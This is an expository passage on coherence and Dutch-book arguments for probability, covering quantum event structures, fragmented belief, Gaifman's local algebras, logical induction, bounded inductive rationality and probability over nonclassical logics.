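where P_H is the projector onto H and tr, the trace, is the sum of an operator's diagonal entries. W has trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. If some line R has probability 1, then p(H) is the squared length of the projection onto H of a unit vector along R. Two agents who both obey the rules and are both certain of R must therefore agree about every other measurement.

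The theorem fails in two dimensions. There each line has only one perpendicular partner, so it belongs to only one measurement and Rule 2 has no effect.

### Leifer's objection to Rule 2

Gleason's theorem makes Rule 2 very powerful, but the betting argument does not support the rule. Suppose an agent gives B a probability of 0.4 when someone measures it with A and 0.6 when someone measures it with C. A bookmaker can buy the cheaper ticket from her and sell her the more expensive one, but he must refund one of them. Pitowsky concedes that breaking Rule 2 causes no sure loss in a single game.

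Pitowsky replies that such an agent misunderstands the game. If her two numbers are probabilities conditional on the choice of measurement, she has placed all the events in one large Boolean algebra. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that for some gambles this distorts the logical relations between the events. She has to invent extra outcomes, or let exclusive outcomes overlap, and then give these extra outcomes or overlaps probability 0 whenever anyone measures. Pitowsky compares her to a person who thinks that a coin has a third side, "belly", which never shows when the coin is tossed. The comparison makes her theory look extravagant, but it does not show that her prices are bad.

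Leifer thinks the defence fails. He calls Rule 2 "noncontextuality", but every state satisfies Rule 2, so this differs from the noncontextuality of states that come from a joint distribution. An agent who broke Rule 2 would face a sure loss if they believed that whenever B came out "yes" alongside A, it would also have come out "yes" alongside C. The two tickets would then be worth the same, and the bookmaker could settle both. But the Kochen–Specker theorem implies that such claims cannot hold for all quantum events. Experiments support Rule 2, though Leifer objects that observed frequencies don't explain it.

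Leifer argues that the justification for Rule 2 has to come from physics. For comparison, someone who believes Newton's laws must give a set of starting positions and velocities the same probability as the set they later evolve into. Otherwise she accepts bets that, by her own beliefs, she is certain to lose. A similar argument for Rule 2 would need a theory of what exists between measurements. Leifer seems right that rationality alone does not justify the rule. For everyday questions the missing premise is easy to supply, since whether a door is locked does not depend on what else anyone asks.

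### Feintzeig's theorem

A hidden-variable theory explains quantum results by supposing that each system has a hidden state that fixes its answers. Some philosophers hoped to keep hidden states without assigning joint probabilities to incompatible questions. Feintzeig (2013), in *Hidden Variables and Commutativity in Quantum Mechanics*, tests this idea using generalized probability spaces, in which events are sets of hidden states. The complement of an event is always an event, and so is the union of two events that do not overlap. The probability of that union is the sum of the two events' probabilities. The overlap of two events need not have a probability.

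The weaker rules allow finitely many events of probability 0 to cover the whole space. An agent with these credences would give away tickets on all of these events and be sure to pay out on at least one. Feintzeig therefore requires that no such cover exist, at least when each event in the collection excludes another. He proves that some quantum experiments have no generalized probability space that meets this condition and also gives every compatible set of questions its correct joint probabilities.

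For any two perpendicular vectors among the 18, the hidden states that assign "yes" to both have probability 0. So do the hidden states that assign "no" to all four vectors in any of the nine sets. These finitely many events cover the whole space, because a hidden state outside all of them would assign "yes" to exactly one vector in every set. That would be a truth assignment, which the Kochen–Specker theorem excludes. Anyone who wants hidden states of this kind must therefore accept the sure loss.

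Feintzeig conjectured that a stricter condition would prevent a sure loss, namely that an event is never more probable than the sum of the probabilities of events that cover it. Wroński and Godziszewski refute this with a counterexample that has six hidden states. They give {1,3,5} a probability of 3/4, {2,4,6} a probability of 1/4 and every other set of three a probability of 1/2. These probabilities satisfy the condition, but they construct bets that lose at least 0.50 in every hidden state. They also prove that a finite generalized probability space avoids a sure loss only if an ordinary probability on the same hidden states extends it.

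These losses depend on the assumption that the hidden state settles every bet. Steeger and Teh point out that the argument is therefore convincing only if the points of the space describe ways the world could be. A theorist who treats the points as a mathematical device can reject the bets, but it is then unclear what the hidden states explain.

### From measurements to beliefs

Some everyday questions resemble incompatible measurements. Kathryn Laskey, in correspondence that Leifer quotes, imagines a town choosing whether to use some land for houses or for a wind farm. A bet on the average size of the houses can't be settled if the town builds the wind farm, so the bookmaker should return the stake. Laskey takes this to show that ordinary probability already covers such cases, and Leifer grants that the disagreement is partly about words.

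In most failures to combine beliefs, the questions can be settled together. Suppose a clerk receives four memos about whether companies A, B, C and D have signed a contract. According to the memos, A and B gave the same answer, B and C did, and C and D did, but D and A gave different answers. The clerk reads one memo a day, believes each and never compares them. If she also thinks each company is as likely as not to have signed, her credences match the four-question state. The memos can't all be true, so a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each day's memo, telephone the four companies to settle the bets and gain at least 1.

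The clerk is not entitled to a refund, because all four answers exist. At least one memo is wrong, and she could have discovered this by comparing the memos. Her safety depends on whether anyone can obtain the answers together, not on whether she thinks about them together.

### Fragmented belief

David Lewis gave a real case in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. A map settles all three claims, and at most two of them can be true. A bookmaker who sold him a ticket on each claim for 1, paying 1 if the claim was true, would therefore have gained at least 1.

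Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory on this idea, which they credit to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. They describe an agent by an access table. Each row assigns a probability function to a condition in which she might have to choose. For example, someone may know how to spell "dreamt" but be unable to complete a six-letter crossword answer ending in MT. Her probability that "dreamt" is an English word spelled that way is high in the row where someone has mentioned the word and low in the row where she sees only the pattern. A choice is rational if it maximises expected utility under the probability function in the row for her current condition.

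Elga and Rayo use several functions because a single function cannot respect all obvious entailments without also respecting many that are far from obvious. If credence does not fall at any step of a proof, it cannot be lower at the end than at the start, however long the proof is. An access table can put different steps in different rows. The agent has to respect an obvious entailment only in the conditions where she is attending to the sentences involved.

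This is still a strong requirement. A poker player who is attending to "ace" and "heart" and assigns them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, with 1/52 for both together, must immediately assign 16/52 to "ace or heart".

The theory also describes thinking. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see this at once, so he considers it part by part. At each step, he conditions every row of his table on how "and", "or" and "not" work for the parts he is attending to. Eventually the sentence has probability 0 in every row, and he declines the bet. He also chooses what to think about next by expected utility, as he makes any other choice. A state on a partial Boolean algebra does not include a rule for how thinking changes belief.

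Watson can learn from conditioning because the rows include possible worlds where words such as "and" have other meanings. He is uncertain whether a sentence is true, given what its words mean. By the same reasoning, every row of Mersenne's table gives probability 0 to 2^67−1 being prime, and he is uncertain only whether the sentence "2^67−1 is prime" is true. That seems to misdescribe him, since he was wondering about a number. Elga and Rayo reply that what a person believes depends on the behaviour that the whole table predicts, and that people show their mathematical beliefs mainly in what they say and infer. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, similarly treats behaviour, such as saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", as the evidence against omniscience. Elga and Rayo's reply accounts for what Mersenne would have said, but it still treats his question about arithmetic as one about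 language.

Like a state, an access table contains several probability functions that each obey the ordinary rules and need not have a joint distribution. But its rows can give the same event different probabilities, which breaks Rule 2. The puzzler might sell a ticket on "some English word ends in MT" for 0.10 when she sees only the pattern, then buy it back for 0.90 once someone mentions "dreamt". A bookmaker who knows her table can plan both trades in advance and gain 0.80. The puzzler has no claim to a refund, because a dictionary settles the bet.

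The table also has no compatibility relation. Every row gives a probability to every proposition, including "A and C", whereas a context covers only its own questions. A partial Boolean algebra could describe a fragmented agent only if each of her fragments covered a limited set of questions and the fragments agreed wherever they overlapped.

Fragments can also be merged in a way that quantum contexts cannot. Watson's rows can all be updated on the same logical information because it is true, and Elga and Rayo assume that each row already gives it positive probability. Merging all the contexts of the 18-vector algebra, however, forces 0 = 1. The clerk's memos also conflict, but she can reject one of them.

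Elga and Rayo describe the agent from outside and do not assume that she stores the table, so it cannot be used to estimate the resources her reasoning requires. Their requirement of coherence among only the sentences she is considering came from Gaifman, whose own theory specifies which sentences and proofs a reasoner can use.

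## Probabilities for sentences when only some proofs are within reach

Mersenne knew enough arithmetic to show that 2^67−1 is composite, but he never did the calculation. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) proposes a way to describe such reasoners, in which the axioms of probability still apply but only proofs built from a fixed finite set of sentences count. Logical induction, a later theory, lets the set of available proofs grow every day and addresses what credences should be before the proofs arrive.

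### Gaifman's local algebras

Gaifman begins with a finite set of available sentences, such as those relevant to an investigation. A proof is a list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is local if every line belongs to the available set. So "2^67−1 is composite" has a local proof only if the set contains every line of at least one of its proofs.

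The conditions on probability are the familiar ones, except that only local proofs count. For available sentences, they come to this:

- P(A) lies between 0 and 1, and P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).
- If A has a local proof, P(A) = 1.
- If "if A then B" has a local proof, P(A) ≤ P(B).
- If "not both A and B" has a local proof, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Under these conditions, A locally implies B if every assignment that meets them has P(A) ≤ P(B). This relation is transitive. If A locally implies B and B locally implies C, then P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C), so A locally implies C even if the sentence "if A then C" is not available. Sentences that locally imply each other always have the same probability, so we can treat them as one event. If the available set contains enough combinations of its sentences, these events form a Boolean algebra, called the local algebra.

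For example, suppose a member of the audience at Cole's lecture in 1903 considers two sentences and their combinations. A is "2^67−1 is prime", and B is "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67−1". She can prove in a step or two that B rules out A, but she has not yet checked the multiplication. Three of the four ways to assign truth values to A and B remain open, and she might weigh them like this:

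| A: the number is prime | B: the product is correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.02 |
| False | True | 0.90 |
| False | False | 0.08 |

The three rows generate a local algebra of eight events. Full arithmetic would leave only two.

The idea has a liberal and a strict version. In the liberal version, every Boolean combination of the starting sentences is available and every tautology counts as proved. With k starting sentences, there are 2^k valuations (assignments of a truth value to every sentence) that respect "and", "or" and "not", and the local theorems exclude some of them. The reasoner's credences come from an ordinary probability distribution over the rest, as in the table. In the strict version, even a tautology needs a local proof. Pettigrew's student may therefore doubt Peirce's law until the lines of its proof become available, whereas the liberal version requires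 her to be certain of it from the start.

The strict version can leave her open to a sure loss. Suppose she has local proofs that no two of the sentences A, B and C are true together, but "A or B or C" is not available. The four conditions allow her to give each sentence a probability of 1/2 and each available disjunction of two, such as "A or B", a probability of 1. A bookmaker can then sell her tickets on A, B and C, each paying 1 if its sentence is true, for 1.50 in total. At most one ticket pays, so she loses at least 0.50. The bookmaker needs only the proofs she already has, applied to the three tickets together. The liberal version prevents this loss because each remaining valuation makes at most one of the sentences true. More generally, a bookmaker who knows only the local theorems cannot guarantee a profit against her in the liberal version, because her credences are an average over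 valuations that he cannot rule out either.

When the available set grows, new lines may complete a proof. The natural way to update is for the reasoner to extend her probabilities to the new sentences without changing the old probabilities, and then condition on whatever she can now prove. If the woman at Cole's lecture works through the long multiplication, B then has a local proof. Conditioning on B removes the first and third rows of the table, which raises her credence in B from 0.90 to 1 and lowers her credence in A from 0.02 to 0.

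A proof therefore changes belief in the same way as an observation, which ordinary probability could not explain. However, the rule doesn't determine which sentences she should consider next, or what credences she should give them when they first become available. It also fails if she proves something she had given probability 0.

### A randomised primality test

Gaifman's main example is a test for prime numbers due to Michael Rabin. To test an odd number n, a computer picks a random number below n, called a base, and performs a short calculation with it. A prime passes for every base, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of them, so the probability that a composite passes any one test is at most 1/4.

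Before any tests, a reasonable credence that n is prime is the density of primes among numbers of that size, which is about 1 in ln n. This is at least 1/1000 for numbers of up to about 434 digits. Suppose n then passes ten tests with independently chosen bases. A composite number would do so with probability at most (1/4)^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. By Bayes' theorem,

P(n is prime | ten passes) ≥ 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,048,576) ≈ 0.99905.

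The prior still matters. Someone who started at one in a million would reach only about 0.51 after the same ten tests.

The calculation is routine, but the ordinary axioms rule it out because they fix the probability that n is prime at 0 or 1 before the first test. The local algebra includes the sentence "n is prime", Rabin's theorem about composites and the reports of the tests, but no complete proof that n is prime or that it is composite. It therefore allows a credence of 0.001 and the increase to 0.999. If n fails a test, the lines of the test's calculation and Rabin's theorem give a local proof that n is composite, and the credence falls to 0.

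The figure of 1/4 comes from the random choice of bases, since n is not random. Gaifman also allows us to combine that figure with a prior about a fixed number, which people seem to do when they rely on such a test.

### Why a limit on proof length fails

Limiting the length of proofs would be simpler, but implication would then not be transitive. Suppose a reasoner must respect an implication only if it has a proof of at most 100 lines, and the shortest proofs of "if A then B" and "if B then C" have 100 lines each. Joining them gives a proof of "if A then C" with about 200 lines, and there may be no shorter one. Equivalence within 100 lines has the same defect.

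Without a transitive equivalence, we cannot group sentences into events, because for some sentences A, B and C, A would be the same event as B, and B the same as C, but A and C would be different.

The limit also doesn't free the reasoner from entailments that take long proofs. Her credences must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(C), whether or not she could find the long proof. By Elga and Rayo's point about obvious entailments, respecting every single step would already make her certain of every theorem. Gaifman's restriction avoids the problem because a chain of inferences stops when it reaches a sentence outside the available set.

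Partial Boolean algebras do not let us keep the limit on proof length, even though they tolerate some failures of transitivity. The argument for this is not Gaifman's. To build a partial Boolean algebra from sentences, we first have to decide which sentences express the same event. "Equivalent within 100 lines" cannot decide this because it is not transitive, whereas equality between events must be, regardless of which events are compatible.

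Suppose we instead make every sentence its own event and let short proofs determine which events imply which. If a and b imply each other, then "a and b" equals both a and b, so a = b. These equalities again form chains of any length. One-way implication need not be transitive in a partial Boolean algebra, as in the example of the four questions in a ring. But if a implies b and b implies c, every state still satisfies ν(a) ≤ ν(b) ≤ ν(c), so credence can't fall from a to c. A partial Boolean algebra restricts which events a reasoner can combine, but a limit on proof length makes it unclear what the events are.

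### Finding every local proof

Gaifman's reasoner must still find every local proof. Suppose a teacher shuffles the lines of a 200-line proof and hands them to a student. Every line is available to her, so the conditions require her to be certain of the conclusion immediately, even though she may need an afternoon to see how the lines fit together. Gaifman limits logical omniscience to a finite set of sentences but still requires it in full within that set. We could describe the student with a smaller set, but then she would have no credence in the lines we left out, even though she can read them.

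The difficulty for a computer depends on the version. In the strict version, a program can go through the list of available sentences repeatedly, marking each one that is an axiom or follows by modus ponens from sentences already marked. Each pass marks at least one more sentence or ends the search, so n sentences require at most n passes. The conditions on probability are then linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

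The liberal version prevents the loss on three tickets that the strict version permits, but it may take exponential time, whereas the strict version takes little computation. To find out whether a combination of sentences is certain under the liberal version, the program must check that no remaining valuation makes it false, and no known method is fast in every case.

### Garber's sentences about entailment

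Daniel Garber had taken a different approach in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the extra shift, and most physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But if the observation E already has probability 1, conditioning on it cannot raise the probability of the theory T.

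Garber suggested that the physicists had learned something else, namely that T entails E. He added a sentence "A entails B" to the language for each pair of ordinary sentences, and let propositional logic treat it as a single unit. Its only connection with A and B is the condition

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Anyone who is certain of A, and certain that A entails B, must be certain of B. The reasoner is still omniscient about propositional logic but can be unsure whether A entails B. Mersenne, for instance, could have had a credence of 0.98 that the axioms of arithmetic entail that 2^67−1 is composite. If he was certain of the axioms, his credence that the number is composite had to be at least 0.98.

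Learning an entailment can now support a theory. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in T. Her credence that T entails E is 0.6 conditional on T being true and 0.3 conditional on T being false. When she sees the derivation, her credence in T rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 1/3.

Her credence in T rises only because 0.6 is larger than 0.3, and Garber's condition does not require that. Since E already has probability 1, the two sides of the condition are equal whatever she thinks about the entailment. If the two numbers were swapped, the same derivation would lower her credence in T. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with exposing flaws in Garber's arguments in 1990.

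Gaifman changes which proofs count, while Garber keeps the usual axioms and uses new sentences to express the uncertainty. Neither gives much guidance about what credence to have before someone finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that Hacking's 1967 proposal, to relax the axioms until the proof is found, has the same problem.

### Logical induction

Logical induction addresses this gap with a standard for a whole history of credences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who every day posts prices for tickets on logical sentences, while a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

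A trader is a program meant to profit from the prices. Each day it produces an order to buy or sell tickets, in time at most polynomial in the number of the day. The order may depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price causes only a small change in the order.

On day n, a trader's tickets give the trader a net worth under each valuation that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. The trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days and all such valuations, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

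Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one ticket on it each day. Until the theorem is published, some valuations make every ticket worthless, so the trader's possible loss grows daily. After publication, every ticket is worth 1, the possible loss stops growing, and the trader's gain rises by 0.50 a day without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

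Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 0.20 and ten on B at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, every remaining valuation makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the tickets are worth at least 10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only on proof, where prices would only forecast which sentences are provable. Using valuations also gives unprovable sentences sensible prices and pushes the prices of A and not-A towards a total of 1.

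The continuity requirement deals with sentences about prices. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50". If the price is 0.40, the sentence is true and buyers profit. If it is 0.60, the sentence is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would want to trade at every price. If its order instead varies continuously with the price, the order must be zero at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, and the market can settle there.

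Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor. Their algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders and admits one more each day. It scales down each trader's orders to keep its losses within a budget, then adds the orders together, giving less weight to traders later in the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing that day. The permitted gains shrink fast enough that their sum over all days is finite, so the combined trader never exploits the market. No single trader on the list can exploit it either, because the combined trader would then exploit it too.

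### What a logical inductor guarantees

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the theory, gives the intuition behind its guarantees. If prices never came to reflect some pattern that a polynomial-time program can identify, a trader could use that pattern to make unlimited profits. The main results in the longer paper include the following:

- *Convergence.* The price of each sentence approaches a limit. If it kept rising and falling by a fixed amount, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.
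- *Coherence in the limit.* The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, and every theorem has a limiting price of 1.
- *Open-mindedness.* A sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Early recognition of theorems.* If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.
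- *Early respect for logical relations.* If exactly one sentence in each of a sequence of triples is true, the three prices on day n approach a total of 1, even while nobody can tell which sentence it is.
- *Statistical patterns.* If no feasible method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is 7" on day n approaches 0.10.

To prove the open-mindedness result, suppose the price of an undecidable sentence fell towards 0. A trader could buy one ticket when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, and so on, never spending more than 1 in total. But the sentence remains true in some valuation, where the trader would own an unlimited number of tickets worth 1 each.

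All these guarantees concern the long run. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. The same is true if we replace the prices on the first million days with bad ones. The criterion therefore allows any answer to a single question with a deadline, such as whether 2^67−1 is prime.

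Mersenne's whole list of exponents shows the difference. Lucas's method, in Derrick Lehmer's later form, decides whether 2^n−1 is prime in about n squarings when n is an odd prime, and the other exponents are easy to decide. A program can therefore write down the correct verdict for each n in time polynomial in n. Each verdict is a theorem, so a logical inductor's price for the nth verdict on day n approaches 1. This guarantee concerns only the limit, so the price on day 67 may still be far from 1.

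Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, even for a better algorithm, no computable function can give, for every theorem and every level below 1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Suppose such a function existed. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's prices after the days the function gives. If the sentence is a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so we would eventually find its price at or below some level after the day given for that level. But no procedure can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

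The algorithm also requires a very large amount of computation. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend it for practical use, and it cannot focus on one question that matters for a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires. If the traders were limited to linear time, the inductor would run faster but learn fewer patterns.

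Some of these limits apply to any theory of this kind. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. If every truth of arithmetic must also have probability 1, then a formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would define arithmetical truth. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that, so the probabilities are not definable in arithmetic. They are therefore not computable either, because definability is a much weaker requirement.

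Mercier and colleagues then require certainty only for sentences the axioms prove. This allows definable probabilities of fairly low complexity, but still no computable ones. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are one example. A program can produce approximations that converge to them, but no program can calculate them to whatever accuracy is requested.

### From credences to choices

A logical inductor assigns credences but does not choose actions. An agent that used these credences to maximise expected utility would need to know what would happen if it took actions that it can already predict it will not take. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

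Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses one option from a finite set, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and attaches a promised reward to it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's average estimate does not exceed its average reward.
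- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The total reward in those tests must fall further and further below the total that the hypothesis promised.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed amount x or the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of π, where x may vary between rounds. One hypothesis recommends the fixed amount and predicts a reward of exactly x. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield 1/2 on average, so the agent's estimates must also approach or exceed 1/2. Because the agent is not allowed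 to overestimate, it must earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. It therefore takes the digit when x is below 1/2 and the fixed amount when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Ordinary decision theory would require the agent to calculate the digit. The new criterion allows it to treat the digit as a fair coin, though learning to do so may take many rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account that limits its bid. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, then pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis keep bidding indefinitely, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero.

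The agent's running time is easier to state than that of logical induction. If each hypothesis runs within a given time bound, the agent needs only that bound multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. Apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the criterion within the hypotheses' own bound. These results describe how running time grows, so we still can't use them to predict how good the agent will be after an hour.

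The criterion also handles decisions that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 1/2, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose, so it also knows that the other option is better, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2 in almost every round. More generally, if an option guarantees some reward, and the agent can identify the option and the amount quickly enough, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The agent can still lose money to a bookmaker at first, but not at a steady rate forever.

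When two such agents play each other, they can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each considers only the current round. But the theorem that permits cooperation also permits many other outcomes, including almost any in which both players do better than they could guarantee alone. It is therefore little help in predicting what two particular agents will do. Unlike Gaifman's and Garrabrant's theories, this one does not ensure that an agent's beliefs about different sentences are consistent with each other. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could ensure this.

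Work on agents that reason about each other still uses both proofs and credences. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When its proof search is limited, FairBot treats an opponent that will probably cooperate like any other whose cooperation it has failed to prove. The survey presents logical induction as a way to give statements about an opponent's cooperation intermediate credences during the search for a proof.

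*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the same kind of self-reference without limiting computation. The possible worlds in its predictor's model may contain other predictors like itself, and the predictor has access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. An agent with limited computation would still need a way to compute the oracle's answers.

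## Averaging over truth assignments that break classical logic

In the liberal version of Gaifman's theory, credences are averages over valuations that respect "and", "or" and "not" but may break the laws of arithmetic. The same method works with valuations that break the laws of logic. It can describe someone who has conflicting information, or no information, about a sentence, but each valuation we add may weaken the constraints on her credences.

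### The averaging rule

We start by choosing which valuations are admissible. A valuation v gives each sentence A a value v(A), usually 1 if A is true and 0 if it is not. A reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over the admissible valuations, and her credence in A is the average of its values:

c(A) = Σ w(v) · v(A), where w(v) is the weight of v.

If the admissible valuations are the rows of a classical truth table, this gives ordinary probability.

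Suppose a ticket on A pays v(A) when v is the correct valuation. With finitely many valuations, credences are coherent exactly when they are weighted averages of the valuations. If they are, a reasoner who buys or sells each ticket at price c(A) has an average gain, under the same weights, of c(A) − c(A) = 0, so no set of bets can lose money under every valuation.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) proves the converse by constructing the losing bets. As in de Finetti's argument about complete sets of answers, the averages fill a solid. If the credences c lie outside it, let c* be the nearest point in the solid. For each sentence A, the bookmaker sells her c(A) − c*(A) tickets at her own price, or buys tickets from her if that number is negative. If valuation v is correct, her total gain is (c − c*)·(v − c), which equals (c − c*)·(v − c*) − |c − c*|². The first term is never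 positive because c* is the nearest point, so she loses at least |c − c*|² under every valuation.

For example, suppose a reasoner has credence 0.7 in A and 0.6 in not-A. In classical logic the solid is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and its nearest point to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45). The bookmaker sells the reasoner 0.15 of a ticket on each sentence for 0.195 in total and pays back 0.15. The reasoner loses 0.045, which is 0.15² + 0.15².

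None of these steps relies on a law of logic. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, point out that de Finetti tacitly assumed that classical logic settles every bet. His argument doesn't need that assumption. According to Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, the accuracy argument for probability also carries over. By the usual squared distance, c* is closer than c to every admissible valuation.

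### Paris's theorem

To use the averaging rule directly, we have to search for suitable weights. Jeff Paris found conditions under which we can check a few axioms instead. In *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001), he applied the betting argument to several logics, including intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not-A" as a law, and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

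Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, state a version for languages with finitely many basic sentences and finitely many valuations. It has three conditions:

- Every valuation gives every sentence the value 0 or 1.
- "A and B" has value 1 exactly when A and B both do, and "A or B" has value 0 exactly when A and B both do.
- A entails B exactly when no admissible valuation gives A a higher value than B.

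Credences are then coherent if and only if they obey three axioms:

- A logical truth has credence 1, and a sentence that entails everything has credence 0.
- If A entails B, then c(A) ≤ c(B).
- c(A or B) + c(A and B) = c(A) + c(B).

Here a logical truth is a sentence that has value 1 under every admissible valuation. None of the axioms involves negation, so the credences in A and not-A need not add up to 1.

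Each valuation obeys the axioms, and so does any weighted average of valuations. Conversely, we can recover the weights from credences that obey the axioms. For each valuation v, let S(v) be the conjunction of everything true under v, counting equivalent sentences once. The weight of v is the credence in S(v) minus the credence in the disjunction of S(u) for every valuation u that makes true every sentence that v makes true, and at least one more. The second axiom ensures that this difference is not negative, and the third ensures that the weights of the valuations where A is true add up to c(A). Any remaining weight goes to a valuation under which nothing is true.

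### True, false and a third status

Stephen Kleene's three-valued truth tables add a status O ("other") between true and false. "A and B" takes the lower status of its two parts, and "A or B" takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves O unchanged. If A has status O, then so do not-A, "A and not-A" and "A or not-A".

The tables do not determine what O means or how a bet on a sentence with value O should pay. Some philosophers think that the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is both true and false. Others think that "this swatch is red" is neither true nor false when the swatch's colour is on the border between red and orange. Williams gives a different payment for each of these readings of O and for a third, on which O means half-true. A ticket on the sentence pays 1 if O means both true and false, nothing if it means neither, and 1/2 if it means half-true.

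Suppose a reasoner gives weight 0.4 to A being true only, 0.3 to O and 0.3 to A being false only. Her credences depend on the reading:

| Sentence | O means both | O means neither | O means half-true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| not-A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A or not-A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A and not-A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |

If O means both, her credences of 0.7 and 0.6, which are incoherent in classical logic, are coherent. She pays 1.30 for the two tickets and gets back 2 with weight 0.3 and 1 with weight 0.7, which is 1.30 on average. We can recover the weights from her credences. The weight on "both" is her credence of 0.30 in "A and not-A", and subtracting it from 0.70 and 0.60 gives 0.40 and 0.30 for the other two valuations.

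If O means neither true nor false, the credences in A and not-A add up to only 0.70. *Partial Probability and Kleene Logic* (Negri 2018) develops probability for partial events. We can picture a partial event as two disjoint sets of outcomes, one where the event happens and one where it fails. Any other outcome leaves the event unsettled. Negation swaps the two sets, so the event for which both are empty is its own negation. A Boolean algebra with more than one element has no such event, so Negri replaces it with a De Morgan algebra that has exactly one. Negri also defines conditional probability for partial events and proves a weak form of Bayes' theorem.

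A reasoner's credences protect her from a sure loss only if they match the way the bookmaker settles bets. Suppose she reads O as "neither" and sells tickets on A and not-A for 0.70 in total, but the contract pays 1/2 on each when A has status O. She then pays out 1 whatever A's status is and loses 0.30. If the contract instead refunds the ticket price when A is neither, as Pitowsky's bookmaker does for questions nobody asks, the fair price of A is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the fair price of not-A is about 0.43. These prices sum to 1 even though her weights have not changed.

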